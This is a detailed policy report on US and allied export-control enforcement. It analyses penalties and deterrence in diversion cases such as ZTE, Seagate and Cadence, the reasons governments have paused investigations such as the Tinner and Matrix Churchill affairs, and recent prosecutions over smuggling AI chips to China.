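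ITT, which made night-vision equipment for US forces, broke arms-export rules from the 1980s until 2006, including by sending technical data to Singapore, China and Britain without permission. In 2000 it reported to the State Department that it had left equipment with foreign customers in breach of its licences, but it omitted material facts. In March 2007 it pleaded guilty to illegal exports and to the omissions, and prosecutors deferred a third charge while a monitor oversaw the company. ITT agreed to pay $100 million, but the government let it spend half of that on developing better night-vision equipment. It is unusual for a penalty to fund the offender's own research, although the government kept the right to share the results with ITT's competitors.

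ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, sent about $32 million of US goods to Iran between 2010 and 2016. The case began after Reuters reported in 2012 on a packing list for an Iranian customer, and a lawyer at ZTE's US subsidiary told the FBI about plans to hide evidence. In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $892 million, with another $300 million suspended. It also accepted a monitor and a suspended seven-year denial of export privileges.

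ZTE then told BIS that it had disciplined the employees involved, although it had paid most of them full bonuses. BIS activated the denial order in April 2018. ZTE, which depended on American chips, stopped its main operations within four weeks. President Donald Trump then said he was working with China's president to get the company back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept BIS-chosen compliance coordinators for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July.

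In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to some foreign-made goods sold to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, announced that it would continue to supply Huawei, while its two competitors stopped, according to BIS's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023). Over the next 13 months Seagate supplied about 7.4 million drives worth $1.10 billion and extended Huawei more than $1 billion in credit. In October 2022 Seagate said that its drives fell outside the US rules. Six months later it admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million, have its compliance audited and accept a suspended five-year denial order. Because the case was settled, no judge ruled on Seagate's interpretation of the law.

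At Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, employees in China hid a customer's identity. In 2015 BIS put the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, on the Entity List, and Cadence's export control officer told staff that sales to it would need a licence. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under another name, according to Mondaq's *Huge Export Penalty For U.S. Technology Company*. The head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. BIS subpoenaed the company in 2021. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty over transactions worth more than $45 million. It also agreed to report to the Justice Department for three years, according to WilmerHale's *Latest DOJ Export Control Enforcement Action Highlights China Risks* (2025).

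Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, shipped partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, finished them there and sent them to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* explains that the company apparently believed the work in Korea was a "substantial transformation" that made the machines non-American. Customs law uses that test, but BIS said the export rules do not. BIS also pointed to internal messages about delays and the risks of being refused a licence and losing SMIC to competitors. Federal prosecutors subpoenaed the company in 2022. In February 2026 it settled with BIS for $252.5 million, two audits and a suspended three-year denial order.

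| Case | Value of the goods | Penalty | First violation to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine (1988) | About $17 million for the four largest machines | About $16,000 in court | About 5 years |
| ITT (2007) | No published total | $100 million, half of it for research | At least 17 years |
| ZTE (2017) | About $32 million | $892 million, plus $300 million suspended | About 7 years |
| ZTE (2018) | No further shipments; false statements to BIS | $1 billion, plus $400 million in escrow | About 1½ years |
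| Seagate (2023) | $1.10 billion | $300 million | 2 years 8 months |
| Cadence (2025) | Over $45 million | Over $140 million after credits | About 10 years |
| Applied Materials (2026) | About $126 million | $252.5 million | 5 years 3 months |

Seagate's case was the quickest of those over shipments, probably because the company had announced what it was doing. Investigators needed much longer when staff hid the buyer or sent goods through another country.

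### The deterrence calculation

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that too many firms had viewed export controls as a cost of doing business. A simple calculation shows when treating them that way would be profitable.

Suppose a firm can make a $5 million profit by selling $10 million of controlled goods to a forbidden buyer, and the penalty is twice the value of the goods, or $20 million. If the firm cares only about profit, it is deterred only when the expected penalty exceeds $5 million, which means the chance of being penalised must be above 5/20, or 25%.

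A 50% profit is high, but Applied Materials reported gross margins of about 47% in the years it shipped to SMIC. A 25% chance of a penalty is hard to reach, because someone has to notice the diversion, agents have to gather enough evidence in time, and officials have to decide to bring the case. If each step has a 60% chance of success, the firm faces a penalty only about 22% of the time.

The threshold changes a good deal with the assumptions:

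| What the firm expects if penalised for the $10 million sale | Cost today | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million at once | $20 million | 25% |
| $20 million after five years, discounted at 10% a year | $12.4 million | 40% |
| Half the value of the goods | $5 million | 100% |
| $20 million and forfeiture of the $10 million the buyer paid | $30 million | 17% |
| $20 million and a one-year export ban that costs $50 million in profit | $70 million | 7% |

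Some real settlements are as lenient as the terms in the third row. Andritz re-exported $3.2 million of industrial refiner plates to Russia and paid a penalty of half their value. On those terms, a firm with a 50% profit margin would break even if BIS penalised every sale. Seagate's penalty was more than twice BIS's estimate of its net profit from the sales, so the break-even chance of a penalty was a little below 50%. If BIS had charged Seagate twice the value of the drives, or $2.2 billion, the break-even chance would have been below 7%.

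Penalties also vary too much for a firm to predict them. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries sent $17.1 million of silicon wafers to a listed Chinese company and paid $500,000, about 3% of the wafers' value. The machine-tool maker Haas Automation agreed to pay BIS $1.5 million, about 51 times the value of the $29,254 in parts that went to listed parties in Russia and China.

An export ban deters only if the firm believes the government will impose it. The ban on ZTE was devastating, but BIS lifted it within three months. The government may hesitate even more to ban a big American manufacturer that U.S. industry depends on, as it hesitated to close the naval fuel plant at Erwin. The suspended orders against Seagate and Applied Materials are therefore probably weaker threats than they would be against a small reseller with many competitors.

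A prison sentence falls on the manager who made the sale, whereas shareholders bear the firm's fine, often years later, when the manager may have left. A manager hoping for a $50,000 bonus has much less to gain than the firm, so even a small chance of prison may stop the sale. But sentences can be short. A US court sentenced Lin Chen to four months for sending chip-making equipment to a listed Chinese entity.

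Damage to a firm's reputation probably adds less to the penalty than firms fear. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found in 2008 that American firms caught misstating their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly had found in 2005 that firms caught polluting lost little beyond the legal costs. A likely explanation is that false accounts hurt a firm's own investors, while pollution mostly hurts people who do no business with it. Diversion looks more like pollution, since the firm's other customers still get what they paid for. Firms that sell to the government or need its licences are an exception.

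### What research on other offences suggests

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist, concluded in a 2013 review of evidence from ordinary crime that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. The calculation, however, treats a higher chance of punishment and a larger punishment as interchangeable, so doubling either has the same effect. If Nagin's conclusion holds for exporters, extra investigators should deter more than larger fines.

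Fines can still work well when violations are easy to see. A 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect, which is discouraging for an agency that sends 41 warning letters for every settlement. But regulators receive regular data on what mills discharge and get no such reports on where exported servers are.

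Foreign bribery may be a closer comparison, because the buyer and the seller both want to keep it secret. Matthew Axelrod, who ran BIS enforcement from late 2021, draws the same parallel in *The New Era of Export Enforcement*. He recalls that bribery became a serious business risk after cases such as that of Siemens, which agreed to pay $450 million in US criminal fines in 2008. Yet Karpoff, Lee and Martin later estimated that bribery remained profitable on average, and that either the chance of being caught or the penalties would have had to be about nine times higher to remove the gain.

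Officials want higher fines. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that current penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", as The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement* reports. He pointed out that the fixed maximum for breaking arms-export rules is about $1.2 million per violation, more than three times the figure for dual-use goods. Raising the dual-use figure would matter mainly for small sales, because large ones already face a higher limit of twice the sale's value. Applied Materials' penalty was at that limit.

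Careless firms need information as well as the threat of penalties. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties have risen while government-led training and outreach have slowed. A larger fine cannot deter a firm that does not know that its buyer is on a list or that the rules cover its product.

### Leniency for firms that disclose

BIS's guidelines set the starting penalty for an ordinary violation at up to the value of the transaction, or up to half that value if the firm disclosed the violation itself. For an egregious violation, the starting penalty is up to the legal maximum, or up to half of that with disclosure. GlobalFoundries and Exyte, a German engineering firm, had both disclosed their shipments. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary had passed $2.85 million of equipment to an SMIC plant, and Exyte paid $1.5 million, against a legal maximum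 of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026).

The argument for leniency is that BIS would never discover many violations by itself. Its agents cannot read every exporter's internal emails, and a prompt report may let them stop the next shipment. But if disclosure halves the penalty, reporting an old violation saves a firm money only if the firm thinks it would otherwise have a more than 50% chance of being penalized. BIS therefore announced in April 2023 that firms that decide not to disclose a significant violation can expect higher penalties, and that firms that report other firms can earn credit for the future, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export enforcement actions see record penalties tougher policies* explains.

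Critics can fairly object that a discount for disclosure makes the original offence cheaper. In the $10 million example, a firm that sold the goods and then disclosed the sale as an ordinary violation would pay at most about $5 million, which is no more than its profit. BIS guards against this in two ways. It gives credit only if the firm comes forward before the government has learned of the violation, and a planned violation should count as egregious, which would raise the starting point to as much as $10 million. The second protection works only if BIS can tell a planned violation from a careless one, and much of its evidence comes from the firm's own investigation, which can be misleading, as ITT's disclosure was.

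Leniency towards a firm is easier to defend if prosecutors still charge the people responsible. In 2024 the Justice Department declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, a laboratory supplier, after the company reported that one of its salesmen had helped a customer send biochemicals to China under false pretences. In September 2025 a court sentenced the salesman, Gregory Muñoz, to 18 months in prison.

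### Did penalties rise 18-fold?

BIS counted about $324 million in export-control penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million. Legal 500 reports that the Commerce and Justice departments, in their joint statement on Megaspeed of 16 November 2026, said penalties had risen 18-fold over the Biden administration. That figure compares only 2025 with 2024, and the rounded amounts give a ratio closer to 20.

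Penalties in 2025 look larger when compared with 2024 than with 2023. In 2023, under the same administration as in 2024, Seagate's penalty alone was $300 million, and all the penalties of 2025 together were only 8% larger than that. Civil penalties were at least 64% lower in 2025 than in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* also recorded more convictions and more months of imprisonment than in any earlier year.

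Two cases account for most of the 2025 total. BIS lists individual cases only for the fiscal year, and penalties from October 2024 to September 2025 came to about $279 million. Cadence accounted for $174 million of that, and Hansen Helicopters and John Walker for another $75 million. A court convicted Hansen and Walker of aircraft fraud and of employing uncertified mechanics and pilots, among other crimes, and their case had little to do with keeping advanced technology from a forbidden buyer. The other cases together came to about $30 million, less than double the 2024 figure.

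The total also includes money that Cadence will not pay. BIS suspended half of the company's $95.3 million civil penalty until Cadence paid its criminal penalty, and the cost to Cadence after such credits was a little over $140 million.

Penalty totals often swing widely from year to year because one case can outweigh all the others. Criminal fines in BIS cases rose 25-fold, from $111,200 in fiscal 2020 to $2.8 million in fiscal 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export enforcement measures see big jump*. Kessler said BIS had already doubled its 2025 civil penalties by July 2026, and one case explains that increase, since Applied Materials' penalty alone was 2.3 times the 2025 total.

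Other measures are mixed. BIS counted 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112, but JD Supra's *Review of 2025 Trade Enforcement*, a lawyer's review of trade cases more broadly, found that criminal enforcement was slower in 2025 than in 2024. The Department of Commerce (2026) told Congress that its enforcement unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, about 90% of which came from Cadence. Penalty revenue may help to justify the unit's budget, but it is a poor measure of deterrence, because a law that deterred everyone would bring in no fines.

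The size of penalties relative to sales is better evidence of a tougher policy. Seagate paid 27% of the value of its shipments, whereas Cadence's civil penalty was about 2.1 times the value and Applied Materials' was twice the value. A practitioner interviewed by Kharon took the Applied Materials penalty as a sign that BIS will seek the largest penalty it can when a firm can offer little in mitigation. But Cadence and Applied Materials are only two cases, and both investigations began under the previous administration.

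## Why do governments pause, narrow or drop diversion investigations?

Officials close many diversion cases because the evidence runs out, which may be how the NUMEC case finally ended. In other cases, they still have leads but pause, narrow or drop the investigation for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Five such reasons are well documented: protecting an intelligence operation, keeping an ally, the government's own part in the trade, a later approval that undercuts the case, and slow handling by the agency in charge.

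### The Tinner family and the CIA

A. Q. Khan built Pakistan's uranium-enrichment programme with parts from private firms, mostly European, and later used similar firms to sell the technology abroad. His network promised Libya a complete plant of gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and gave it plans for a bomb. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Marco and Urs made equipment and trained technicians for the network.

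Intelligence agencies may have let Khan go as early as 1975, when the Dutch authorities suspected him of copying centrifuge designs while he worked for a Dutch engineering firm. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said 30 years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could follow him. This is only Lubbers's recollection, but Khan did leave for Pakistan in December 1975, and his network was still trading in 2003.

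By then the CIA had recruited the Tinners. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial and whose institute had earlier helped the prosecutors, describe in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* a contract of 18 June 2003 under which a CIA front company paid the family $1 million. That October, the authorities stopped a German ship on its way from Dubai to Libya with parts for 2,208 centrifuges. They seized most of the cargo in Italy but missed some, which went on to Libya, according to the Swiss Federal Criminal Court's judgment (Bundesstrafgericht, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012*). In December Libya gave up its weapons programme.

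The operation created a problem for Switzerland because American agents had worked there without going through its courts. *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, reconstructs the government's response. In March 2004 the justice minister, Christoph Blocher, learned that the Tinners had worked for US intelligence. He decided that if prosecutors ever asked for permission to bring a case, he would advise the cabinet to refuse. Prosecutors did not open their investigation until October.

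Prosecutors needed the cabinet's permission to charge political offences, in this case illegal acts for a foreign state and military espionage. They asked in April and October 2006, and the cabinet refused both requests in August 2007. The foreign minister had argued that a trial could expose efforts to find the rest of Khan's network and badly damage relations with Washington. The refusals narrowed the case but left the main charge, helping to make nuclear weapons, intact.

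The cabinet's next decision did much more harm. On 14 November 2007 it secretly ordered the destruction of everything seized in the case. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found at least 200 pages of nuclear weapon plans among the papers seized from the Tinners. The justice ministry had told the cabinet that terrorists might obtain the plans, that holding them broke the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sorting them from the other papers would be too difficult. It had also warned that prosecutors would probably have to drop the case. According to Albright and Rietz, the government destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives.

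The Délégation des Commissions de gestion examined these reasons and called the order disproportionate. The ministry had known about the plans for 16 months without a serious security alert, and the treaty allowed Switzerland to keep them for as long as a prosecution needed them. The United States had offered in November 2006 to store the sensitive papers and give Swiss prosecutors access, but the cabinet never considered the offer. The IAEA had not asked for the destruction, and in early 2008 it asked the Swiss to delay destroying the less sensitive papers because they might identify undiscovered members of the network.

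The cabinet gave the IAEA a few months to study about 20 binders. The examining magistrate, the judge who prepared the case for trial, could also read them but take only handwritten notes. In July 2008 the head of the federal police office ordered his officers not to help the magistrate recover copies of the missing documents.

Copies of the destroyed files survived, and in December 2008 a prosecutor found the police's final report and 39 binders of attachments in an archive. TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that the government first wanted to destroy the sensitive copies too, but in 2009 gave prosecutors a version with filler text in place of the weapon details. The government kept the copies until the final judgment, and could have handled the originals the same way two years earlier.

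The Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012. Marco received 41 months and Urs 50, almost exactly the time each had already spent in custody, while Friedrich received a suspended 24-month sentence. The judges wrote that the offences deserved about five years, and clearly more for Friedrich. They accepted the deal because prosecutors said they would struggle to prove the case at a full trial, and because more of the charges would pass the limitation period in the meantime. Prosecutors had already dropped other offences because of the time limit, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011).

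The missing files may also have hurt the defendants. The Tinners said they had helped expose Libya's programme, but the cabinet had destroyed the records of their work with the Americans, so the Bundesstrafgericht could not tell how much they had contributed. The judges gave them no credit for this work, partly because they thought the Tinners had done it for money and out of fear.

Protecting the CIA's source was a good reason for secrecy in the summer of 2003, when exposure could have warned Khan and Libya. That reason was much weaker in 2007, after Libya had given up its programme and Malaysian police had published the Tinners' names. The foreign minister's concern about undiscovered members of the network was still partly justified, but the authorities could have addressed it by holding a closed hearing instead of destroying the files.

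### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

In the 1980s the United States relied on Pakistan to pass weapons to Afghans fighting the Soviet army. The Solarz Amendment threatened to end aid to countries that smuggled nuclear goods out of the United States, and the Pressler Amendment of 1985 allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device. An ordinary smuggling case could therefore put a large aid programme at risk.

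In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a businessman living in Canada, who had tried to get a Pennsylvania company to sell him 25 tonnes of a very strong steel used in centrifuges. The company had alerted the government, and an undercover agent had taken over the negotiations, so the steel never left the country. A jury convicted Pervez that December.

Richard Barlow, then a CIA analyst who tracked Pakistan's purchases, says the agents had hoped to catch someone more important, a retired Pakistani general who was directing Pervez. In his account, reported by the Lokmat Times, the general was supposed to come to Pennsylvania, but State Department officials warned Pakistan about the arrest warrant. Prosecutors never charged an official over this allegation. Barlow sees the war in Afghanistan as the motive. He says in ANI's *US ignored Pakistan's nuclear weapons development despite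 repeated warnings* (2025) that Washington ignored or played down warnings because it needed Pakistan's help there.

Officials said the government had followed the law. In January 1988 President Ronald Reagan accepted that the Pervez case triggered the Solarz Amendment, then used his power to waive the penalty in the national interest. He and President George H. W. Bush also made the Pressler certification every year until 1989. They read "possess" narrowly, so that a country could have all the parts of a bomb without possessing one. Officials also argued that cutting off aid would remove a reason for Pakistan to hold back.

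The influence did not stop the programme. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the United States learned in 1989 that Pakistan had assembled a nuclear warhead, which led it to end military and financial aid. The aid stopped in October 1990, 20 months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. The timing fits Barlow's explanation, though the intelligence had also become harder to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service (2005) lists the Pressler Amendment among the "failed efforts" to reconcile Cold War aims with non-proliferation.

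Barlow moved to the Pentagon in 1989, where he objected that officials were misleading Congress about Pakistan. He lost his security clearances and then his career there. Ploughshares' *U.S. allowed Pakistan to acquire nuclear technology without informing Congress* recounts that the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that the Pentagon had fired him for objecting. The Pentagon denied that it had retaliated. Pakistan's later nuclear tests showed that he was right about its programme, but not why he lost his job. When the Senate referred his claim for compensation to the Court of Federal Claims, the government withheld documents as state secrets, so the court had to decide without some of the evidence. It found against him in 2002.

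Reagan's waiver deserves some credit because it put a foreign-policy choice in writing, under the president's name, where Congress could challenge it. If officials did warn Pakistan, as alleged, they made the same choice secretly and let a suspect escape. Diplomacy can also undo a penalty after a case has ended, as when President Trump intervened to lift ZTE's export ban, but by then the public knows what the firm did.

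### Matrix Churchill and the British ministers

Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned firm in Coventry, England, made computer-controlled machine tools and sold them to Iraq under British export licences. The firm stated in its applications that the tools were for general engineering, but Iraqi factories used them to make munitions.

British guidelines from the Iran–Iraq war, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Scott Inquiry Report*, ruled out new orders for defence equipment that would "significantly enhance" either side's ability to fight. After the ceasefire of August 1988, three junior ministers relaxed the policy for Iraq without telling Parliament. British intelligence had reported in late 1987 that Matrix Churchill's machines were going to munitions factories, but the government went on approving the firm's exports. The firm's managing director, Paul Henderson, was giving British intelligence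 information about Iraq.

The customs service, which enforced export law, was not part of this arrangement and began to investigate in 1990. It asked the intelligence agency whether Henderson's help was a reason not to prosecute him, and the agency said it was not. In October 1990 customs officials warned the trade ministry that the defendants might say ministers had encouraged firms to be vague about their exports. The ministry worried about ministers having to give evidence and about intelligence sources. Prosecutors still charged Henderson and two colleagues with deceiving the government to obtain licences.

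Before the trial in October 1992, ministers signed public interest immunity certificates, which ask a judge to keep documents secret. The documents supported the defendants' claim that the government had known what they were doing. After reading them, the judge ordered most of them released. About four weeks into the trial, Alan Clark, one of the three ministers, admitted that he had been "economical with the actualité" in earlier evidence, according to Oxford University Press's *The Scott Report*. He had known that Iraq could use the machines to make shells. The prosecution collapsed and the defendants went free, years after the machines had reached Iraq.

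The government appointed a judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. In February 1996 he criticised ministers for failing to tell Parliament the truth about exports to Iraq. The Independent's *Ministers' decision prevented change in guidelines being revealed to MPs* reports that he held the Attorney General, Sir Nicholas Lyell, personally responsible for the failure to tell the trial judge that the minister Michael Heseltine thought the defence should see some of the documents.

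Ministers rejected the accusation that they had been willing to let innocent men go to prison, and told the House of Commons that there had been no conspiracy or cover-up (Hansard, 1996). In the Attorney General's Chambers' *Public Interest Immunity* (1996), the government argued that ministers had a legal duty to claim secrecy and that weighing the claim against the interests of justice was the court's job. The judge overruled them, so the safeguard worked, but he had to decide without knowing that Heseltine doubted the case for secrecy. A more deferential judge might have kept the papers closed.

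The government's consent made a diversion case hard to bring. Prosecutors had to show that the firm had deceived the officials who issued the licences. If those officials already knew the real use, the firm had hardly deceived them, even though its forms were misleading. Before deciding whether to charge anyone, investigators should have asked in 1990 what ministers knew. Instead, the customs service spent two years pursuing the suppliers, and the public learned only by accident what ministers had known.

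### Loral, Hughes and the 1998 launch waiver

Two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, helped China find out why its rockets had failed. A rocket carrying a Hughes satellite exploded in January 1995, and another carrying a Loral satellite crashed in February 1996. After the second accident, Loral led a review by industry experts and sent the Chinese the review's report before the State Department had seen it. Loral called this an employee's mistake. Rockets and long-range missiles share much of their technology, so the concern was that the advice could also improve China's missiles.

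The State Department referred the matter to the Justice Department, which opened a criminal investigation in 1997. That year a Pentagon assessment concluded that the review had harmed national security. Nobody could take back the advice, so the government only had left to decide whether to punish the firms and whether to let them sell China anything more.

In February 1998 President Bill Clinton had to decide whether Loral could export another satellite, Chinasat 8, for launch on a Chinese rocket. Sanctions imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 barred such exports unless the president waived them in the national interest. The Justice Department warned that a waiver could seriously damage any prosecution of Loral. The State Department and the Pentagon supported the launch, and Clinton signed the waiver. His officials pointed out that earlier presidents had approved similar launches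 and that Loral faced no charges.

The Justice Department's concern was understandable, because to convict Loral, prosecutors would have had to persuade a jury that the firm had knowingly broken rules that mattered. Defence lawyers could have replied that the president, knowing about the investigation, had since approved another deal of the same kind. The new export had no legal bearing on what happened in 1996, but the argument might well have persuaded jurors. Hughes had an even stronger argument, because a Commerce Department official had cleared its exchange with the Chinese after the 1995 explosion, although the State Department later said that Commerce had lacked the authority to do so.

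The waiver also looked bad because Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. The White House and Schwartz denied any connection, and the Justice Department found no basis for charges over it.

Neither Loral nor Hughes faced a criminal trial. In January 2002 Loral agreed to pay a civil penalty of $14 million and spend $6 million more on compliance, without admitting wrongdoing, and prosecutors closed their investigation. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in March 2003. No one can say how much the waiver contributed to the lack of a trial. Even without it, prosecutors would have had difficulty proving that engineers knew they were breaking the law, and Hughes paid more than Loral although the waiver was for a Loral satellite.

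Chinasat 8 never went to China. Congress moved control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which did not allow the export, and a different owner launched the satellite on a European rocket in 2008. The government had weakened its own case to allow an export that it later stopped. Postponing the export decision until prosecutors had decided whether to charge anyone would have delayed one commercial launch, though possibly by four years.

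### McDonnell Douglas and the machine tools at Nanchang

Investigations can also stall because officials handle them slowly, and the delay had measurable effects in the case of McDonnell Douglas, an American aircraft maker. The company sold used machine tools from a plant in Ohio to CATIC, a Chinese state aerospace company, which said it would use them to make airliner parts at a new centre in Beijing. Some officials worried about military use, so when the Commerce Department licensed the sale in September 1994, it restricted where CATIC could keep the machines and what it could make with them.

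CATIC never built the Beijing centre. It sent six of the machines to a factory in Nanchang, more than 800 miles south of Beijing, that also made military aircraft and missiles. McDonnell Douglas reported this to Commerce in April 1995.

GAO examined Commerce's response to the diversion in a 1996 report on machine-tool exports to China. About six weeks after learning of the diversion, Commerce suspended the licences for four machines that had not yet left the United States. It refused to let the diverted machines stay in Nanchang and arranged for CATIC to move them to a Shanghai factory that assembled the airliners. GAO found that CATIC moved them before anyone in Nanchang could misuse them. But Commerce did not formally open an investigation until six months after the company reported the diversion. It had treated the case as a licensing problem, which it handled fairly well.

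Agents in Los Angeles then asked for a temporary denial order against CATIC. Commerce headquarters turned them down, according to the House select committee on technology transfers to China, chaired by Representative Christopher Cox. The refusal had some justification, since such an order must prevent an imminent violation and Commerce had already stopped the remaining machines. But CATIC had broken the conditions of a licence within months of receiving it, and an order would also have covered the American goods it bought through other channels.

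A grand jury indicted McDonnell Douglas, CATIC and others on 19 October 1999, five years and five weeks after Commerce issued the licences. One defendant, a McDonnell Douglas employee named Robert Hitt, argued that the conspiracy charge against him had missed the five-year deadline. The charge concerned false statements made to obtain the licences, so the courts held that the conspiracy had ended when Commerce issued them. The charge was dismissed as five weeks late, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2001. Commerce had left the case unopened for six months. Hitt never had to answer the accusation, and he should be presumed innocent of it.

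The companies settled in 2001. A CATIC subsidiary in California, TAL Industries, pleaded no contest and paid about $2.3 million in criminal and civil fines. McDonnell Douglas, by then part of Boeing, paid $2.1 million, and prosecutors dropped the charges against it. CATIC had paid about $5.4 million for the machines and other equipment, so the fines totaled about four-fifths of the price.

### When a pause is worth its cost

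Investigators may delay action while they watch a network to find its other members, and a regulator may hold back to avoid exposing a criminal case. Both kinds of pause are easy to defend in principle, but they can fail if the goods keep moving.

Suppose agents have identified one of four suppliers in a smuggling ring, and each supplier sends 50 controlled servers a month. If the agents act at once, they stop 50 servers a month and the other three suppliers continue. If they watch for three months first, the known supplier sends another 150 servers. If watching reveals the other three suppliers, the agents can stop an extra 150 servers a month, which makes up for the delay within one month. If the chance of finding the others is only one in three, the expected gain falls to 50 servers a month, and making up for the delay takes three months.

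Every month of watching lets another 50 servers through, while the chance of learning something new usually falls. A pause of a few months can therefore be sensible even when a pause of several years isn't. The harm from waiting also depends on whether agents can stop the goods without alerting the ring. In the Pervez case, agents lost nothing by waiting because the seller was working with them. Khan, however, could use each year of watching to build up his network and train other countries' technicians.

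A pause that protects officials from embarrassment, or that nobody decided on, is much harder to defend. Governments describe both as protecting security or a continuing investigation, so outsiders have difficulty telling which kind of pause they are seeing. Five tests help because each depends on whether an official took a specific action.

| Test | A decision that met it | A decision that failed it |
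|---|---|---|
| Did someone write down the reason at the time? | Reagan waived the Solarz penalty publicly and in his own name | The Swiss cabinet's minutes for 14 November 2007 show no weighing of the interests at stake |
| Did the pause have an end date? | The Swiss cabinet gave the IAEA until 30 May 2008 to study the remaining papers | Prosecutors waited 16 months for an answer to their first request in the Tinner case |
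| Did officials limit shipments meanwhile? | Commerce suspended the licences for the last four machines for CATIC | Britain went on licensing Matrix Churchill's exports after intelligence warnings |
| Did they preserve the evidence? | Switzerland gave prosecutors copies without the weapon details in 2009 | Switzerland destroyed most of the originals in February 2008 |
| Did someone outside the agency review the decision? | The Matrix Churchill judge read the secret documents himself | The Swiss oversight committee learned of the destruction order three months late |

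Officials who pause an investigation should record the reason in writing at the time, so that they can't choose the best justification afterwards. The reason should name the harm that acting now would cause, since "national security" alone could cover anything. The pause should also have an end date, so that someone has to decide again with newer facts. The pause can continue past that date, but whoever extends it has to sign for the extension. In an American civil case, the date should also leave enough time to bring the case before the five-year limit, since the government can otherwise lose the chance to bring it.

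Limits on shipments matter most for public safety. If secrecy rules out a public order, an agency can hold a cargo for a routine inspection or send private letters to the main suppliers. Sometimes even these steps would alert the suspects, and officials then have to accept some losses. They should estimate those losses beforehand so they can tell when the losses have become too great to continue the pause.

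Preserving the evidence is a small burden by comparison and keeps every later option open, including an acquittal. Dangerous material such as bomb plans may justify locking papers away or removing some pages, but it rarely justifies destroying a company's invoices.

The reviewer has to learn of the decision early enough to change it. The Swiss committee had the legal right to see every secret document on the Tinners. In September 2007 it asked the justice minister about the case, and he said the prosecution would take its normal course. Two months later he proposed destroying the files, without telling the committee. When the committee intervened in February 2008, it still did not realise that the order covered more than the weapon plans, and most of the files had been destroyed by the end of that month. A duty to notify the reviewer before a decision takes effect would have been more useful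 than the right to ask questions afterwards.

In an open case such as Megaspeed's, the public can see whether suppliers are still allowed to ship, because restrictions such as Entity List entries and denial orders are published. The written reason, the end date and the state of the evidence are usually not public, so a reviewer with access to the files would have to check them.

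## How have suspected diversions of AI chips been investigated so far?

Since August 2025, US prosecutors have announced a series of cases over the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department in November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) reported 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving chips worth billions of dollars.

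The departments did not name the six investigations, but six cases that prosecutors announced between August 2025 and October 2026 have 17 defendants in total. That total matches only if Hao Global, a Texas company, is counted as a defendant alongside its owner, so the cases listed below are probably the same six, but the list is not official. The values, routes and methods are allegations, except where a defendant has admitted them in a guilty plea.

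| Case (number charged) | Alleged value | Alleged route to China | Alleged concealment | Known checks or interventions | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions (2) | Tens of millions of dollars | From California through Singapore and Malaysia | False export declaration | Failed end-use check in Singapore; seizure of phones | Arrests, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor (4) | 400 chips, plus two shipments that never arrived | From Florida through Malaysia and Thailand | Front company, false contracts | Interception of two shipments | Charges, November 2025 |
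| Operation Gatekeeper (4) | At least $160 million | From warehouses in the United States | New labels, papers for generic computer parts | Undercover agent; seizure of chips and cash | Two guilty pleas, October 2025; charges against two other men |
| Order for Thai companies (3) | About $170 million | From California through Thailand | Thai companies as nominal buyers | Seller's own questions, January 2024 | One arrest and two surrenders, March 2026 |
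| Super Micro (3) | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted in spring 2025 | From the United States through Taiwan and South-East Asia | Unmarked boxes, replica servers | Company audit, August 2025; Commerce inspection, December 2025 | One guilty plea, October 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer (1) | More than $300 million | Through third countries | False paperwork | Not public | Arrest, October 2026 |

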